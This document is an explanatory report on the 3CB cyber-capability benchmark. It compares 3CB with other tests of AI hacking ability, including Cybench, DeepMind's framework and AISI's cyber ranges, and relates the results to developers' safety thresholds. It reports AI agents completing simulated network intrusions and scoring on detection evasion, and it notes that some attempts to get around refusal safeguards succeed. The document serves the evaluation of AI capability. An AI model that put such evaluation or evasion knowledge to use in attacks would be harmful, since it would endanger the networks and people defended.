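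The choice of tasks may be the biggest difference, though the different prompts and the missing communication protocols also matter. Two of the 11 tasks are not in the paper's table, and the 11 include none of the four withheld challenges. Leaving out hard tasks raises the average. If GPT-4o's 73% covers all 15 challenges, and if its completion rates were 3% for Credential Access and at most 10% for Execution, then dropping just those two would raise its average to about 83%, slightly above the new score, even with the same prompts and scoring.

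Even in a perfect replication, nine successes out of 11 would leave a wide margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 98%. That is too imprecise to contradict the original result or to give it much support.

The software has changed since GPT-4o scored 0.818. In April 2026, the maintainers replaced the default agent, which could get stuck when a content filter repeatedly stopped the model's output. The new agent reminds a stalled model to submit its answer, and the maintainers warn that this may encourage early submissions. On 1 May, they fixed an error in the new agent, which had treated each challenge's maximum number of turns as the number of answers the model could submit. The agent now stops after that number of actions, as in the original harness. The score predates both changes, since it appears in an earlier copy of the documentation, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities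 Benchmark (3CB)*. The maintainers have not published a new score, and the effect of the changes on GPT-4o is unknown.

Nobody appears to have published 3CB scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The Inspect Evals instructions use GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.1 as examples of models to test but include no results for either.

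## How does 3CB compare with other tests of dangerous cyber capability?

Evaluators judge the hacking ability of AI models with several kinds of test, and a success means something different in each.

| Kind of test | A success shows that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, such as WMDP | the model knows relevant facts | it can use them in a terminal |
| Competition tasks, such as Cybench | it can solve a self-contained puzzle | it remembers the solution, or could attack anything less tidy |
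| Single techniques, as in 3CB | it can carry out one version of a technique | it can carry out other versions or combine techniques |
| Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps | it can combine techniques into a whole attack | it would get past people defending the network |
| Human-uplift trials | people achieve more with its help | it could do the work alone |

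Knowledge tests are the least expensive. Experts wrote WMDP's cyber questions as proxies for dangerous skills, and a model that gets most of them wrong probably lacks knowledge that an attacker needs. A high score is harder to interpret. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) points out that it is difficult to write questions that resist memorization and also reflect what attackers do.

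### Why a percentage means little by itself

In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75% on 3CB but solved 7 of the 40 tasks in *Cybench* (17.5%) without hints. GPT-4o averaged 73% on 3CB and solved 12.5% of the *Cybench* tasks. Most of the gap is probably because *Cybench*'s tasks are harder, though 3CB's figures are also higher because it keeps each model's best configuration.

Cybench, unlike 3CB, lets readers compare models with people, because it records how long the first team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, which is more useful for an official to know than a success rate of "17.5%". The 3CB paper reports no human times.

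The ranking of models depends on how testers score them. On Cybench, OpenAI's o1-preview solved fewer whole tasks than GPT-4o (10% against 12.5%), but when the testers broke the tasks into smaller questions, it answered the largest share of any model, 46.8%.

By November 2025 the top Cybench score was 82%, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. The comparison with 2024 is rough because some of the newer scores cover only a subset of the tasks. Memorization can't explain the whole rise, because models also improved on Irregular's own private set of hard tasks, where they scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

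Equal scores on different tests can reflect different levels of capability. GPT-4o scored 73% on 3CB, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the same success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

### Does covering the tactics measure offensive ability?

3CB's authors assumed that a sample of techniques, with at least one for every ATT&CK tactic, would show how capable an attacker a model is. But an attack is a sequence, and a model may perform every technique separately and still fail to chain them. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, and an agent has a chance $p$ of success per try and gets $r$ tries at each step. If the tries are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

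$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^r\right)^n$$

If an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets one try at each, with a 75% chance of success, it completes about one attack in 10,000. With a 90% chance per try, it completes 3% of attacks. With a 75% chance but three tries at each step, it completes 60%. (This calculation and the others below are not from the sources.) So success in a long attack can depend more on noticing a failure and trying again than on skill at each step. An agent can also retry within a 3CB challenge, where it always knows which problem it is working on, but in a long attack it has to work out which of its earlier steps went wrong.

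The formula can also overestimate the model's ability, because an average of 75% can include techniques that the model can't perform at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never solved the Execution challenge, so retrying wouldn't help if an attack required that skill.

GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A model that had a 73% chance of completing each step and stopped at its first failure would average 2.7. The two figures may be close by luck, since nobody has matched the difficulty of AISI's steps to that of 3CB's challenges. Still, GPT-4o's results show that a model can score high on 3CB and complete very few steps of a real sequence. GPT-4o also seems to be the only model with published results on both tests, so nobody can yet check whether models with higher 3CB scores get further.

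Irregular explained in late 2025 that models were good at tactics but poor at strategy. They often produced the right command, but over thousands of interactions they lost track of the goal, forgot what they had learned about the network, and didn't know what to try after a dead end. Better tools can partly compensate for these weaknesses. Anthropic reports that with a toolkit called Incalmo, every model it tested at least partly succeeded in a simulation of the Equifax data breach, although the simulated networks had no active defences. A failure to chain steps may therefore be partly due to poor elicitation, as with a failed 3CB challenge.

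The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because an attacker needs only one route that works. A model that fails half of 3CB's challenges might still complete an attack that avoids those techniques. Broad coverage is more useful for showing defenders what a model can already do than for predicting whether its attacks would succeed.

### How Google DeepMind chose its tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ATT&CK, together with the Lockheed Martin model that 3CB's developers chose not to use. 3CB's developers chose tasks based on which techniques were relevant and practical to simulate, whereas the DeepMind team considered which stages of an attack take attackers the most time, money and expertise, and whether AI could reduce those demands.

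"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on records of past incidents. It selects seven attack patterns, including phishing, malware and denial of service, based on how common and severe each is and how much AI could help with it. It then uses incident data and experts' estimates of relative cost to identify bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up. Its 50 challenges test the skills needed at those stages and come from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs.

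An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. The overall success rate of 22% mostly reflects the mix of difficulty levels, since 40 of the 50 challenges were medium or hard. The breakdown by skill is more informative. The model succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution but only 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

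The DeepMind approach gives a better reason for including any particular task. If attackers already find a step easy, a model that can do it adds little danger, yet in 3CB that step counts as much as any other. But Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that measuring bottlenecks is subjective. Past misuse is also an imperfect guide to what attackers will try once AI makes new things easy, and a sample spread across all of ATT&CK is less affected by that error. Outsiders can't rerun private tasks, though anyone can run 11 of 3CB's. Some of DeepMind's 50 challenges require an agent to combine several skills in a simulated network, but none of the reported results is for a complete attack of the seven kinds.

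### Attacks from start to finish

AISI built cyber ranges to fill this gap. In the first, The Last Ones, an agent must move through a company network and steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need differ between publications (20 hours in one, 14 in another), so the comparison with humans is approximate here too.

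For AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from GPT-4o's 1.7 steps to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress also depended on inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works, in a roughly log-linear way:

$$\text{steps completed} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

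Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of steps, $b$. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. An attacker could get these gains by spending more money, without needing more skill. 3CB can't measure the effect of extra tokens well because its challenges are short and limit the number of turns.

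The best run in that study reached 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI judged this equivalent to about 6 of the expert's 14 hours, or 43%, so a count of steps can also overstate a model's progress. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged under 1.5 steps.

Models soon got past these limits. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By then the best models succeeded nearly every time on even the longest of AISI's single tasks, so the collection had almost stopped being useful for testing them.

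Both ranges represented small, weakly defended networks, and AISI had deliberately built a route through The Last Ones. It therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

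*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its results are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even that reliability would be very dangerous at this price.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of defenders seems the more important limitation, because a real company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours.

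### What harder ranges can measure

In a 3CB challenge, the designer knows the solution and the agent knows that one exists. On the Zero Energy range, the agent had to find out whether there was a way in. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes further by using copies of real systems. Every run has the same starting point and objective, so testers can still compare models.

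Harder tests also separate strong models that look alike on individual skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation. On tasks that simulated network attacks, the scores were 100% and 94%, and on evasion they were 52% and 51%. These differences are modest, but on Zero Energy one model succeeded in every completed run and the other never did. Two different organisations ran these tests, with different set-ups, but 3CB's easier challenges seem unlikely to have revealed the difference. The evasion scores show that the best models have not yet mastered every individual skill.

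### Tests with people

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this by giving people eight hours to solve hacking challenges with access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even people with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an LLM agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person only had to deal with stuck processes.

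The models in the second study were newer and could also act on their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. When people had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, an agent's score was a poor guide to what novices could achieve. But if a novice can simply start the agent and wait, the agent's ability limits what the novice can achieve, and tests of autonomous agents such as 3CB become more relevant to amateur attackers than they were in 2024.

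Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model exploit the progress another model had left on a target, which supports 3CB's practice of resetting its containers between runs. They conclude that future tests need active defenders. Tests without defenders also don't measure how much AI might help the defence.

### From test results to decisions

In their safety frameworks, AI developers define dangerous levels of ability in advance, test each new model for them and add protections if a model reaches one. OpenAI has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

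OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating. After preliminary tests of Astra, it said it could not rule out a Critical rating, which it later gave to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI considers its Zero Energy results to support a Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had no active defenders. Whether a model meets the threshold can therefore depend heavily on how "hardened" is defined.

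Because of this rating, OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals and monitoring, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

3CB could not have settled whether Astra was Critical. Its challenges are not hardened targets, so solving all 15 would not show that a model had reached the Critical threshold, and failing some would not rule that out. The warning levels on 3CB's website are a kind of threshold, but 3CB offers no evidence linking 13 solved challenges to any particular amount of harm.

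More realistically, 3CB could serve as an early warning. A developer could run it cheaply on a small model and pay for a cyber range only if the model did well. This would be most useful for open models, whose developers can't monitor how people use them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and links them partly to cheap, capable open models. According to the agency, the attackers are not exploiting new weaknesses. Ordinary techniques like those in 3CB are therefore still worth testing, even if they no longer challenge the leading models.

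The NCSC's report is also relevant to an argument that Epoch AI, a research group, attributes to sceptics. They point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a prediction of disaster, since harm also depends on safeguards, defenders and attackers' aims. But it is a weaker reason for calm, because AI can make ordinary attacks faster and more frequent long before it causes a catastrophe.

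### Who uses 3CB?

Researchers know 3CB mainly from lists of benchmarks. *LLM agents security duality* includes it in a table of benchmarks and warns that the scores should not be used to rank models across different tests. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) and *CyberCertBench* (2026) also cite it. 3CB's inclusion in Inspect Evals, a community collection, makes it easy to run but does not mean that AISI relies on it.

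General searches for 3CB found no report by an AI company or a government that uses its scores. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such searches could miss a mention inside a long safety report. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper does not cite 3CB, although it appeared five months after 3CB and also drew on ATT&CK. It said existing tests neglected evasion and persistence, but 3CB already had challenges in both areas.
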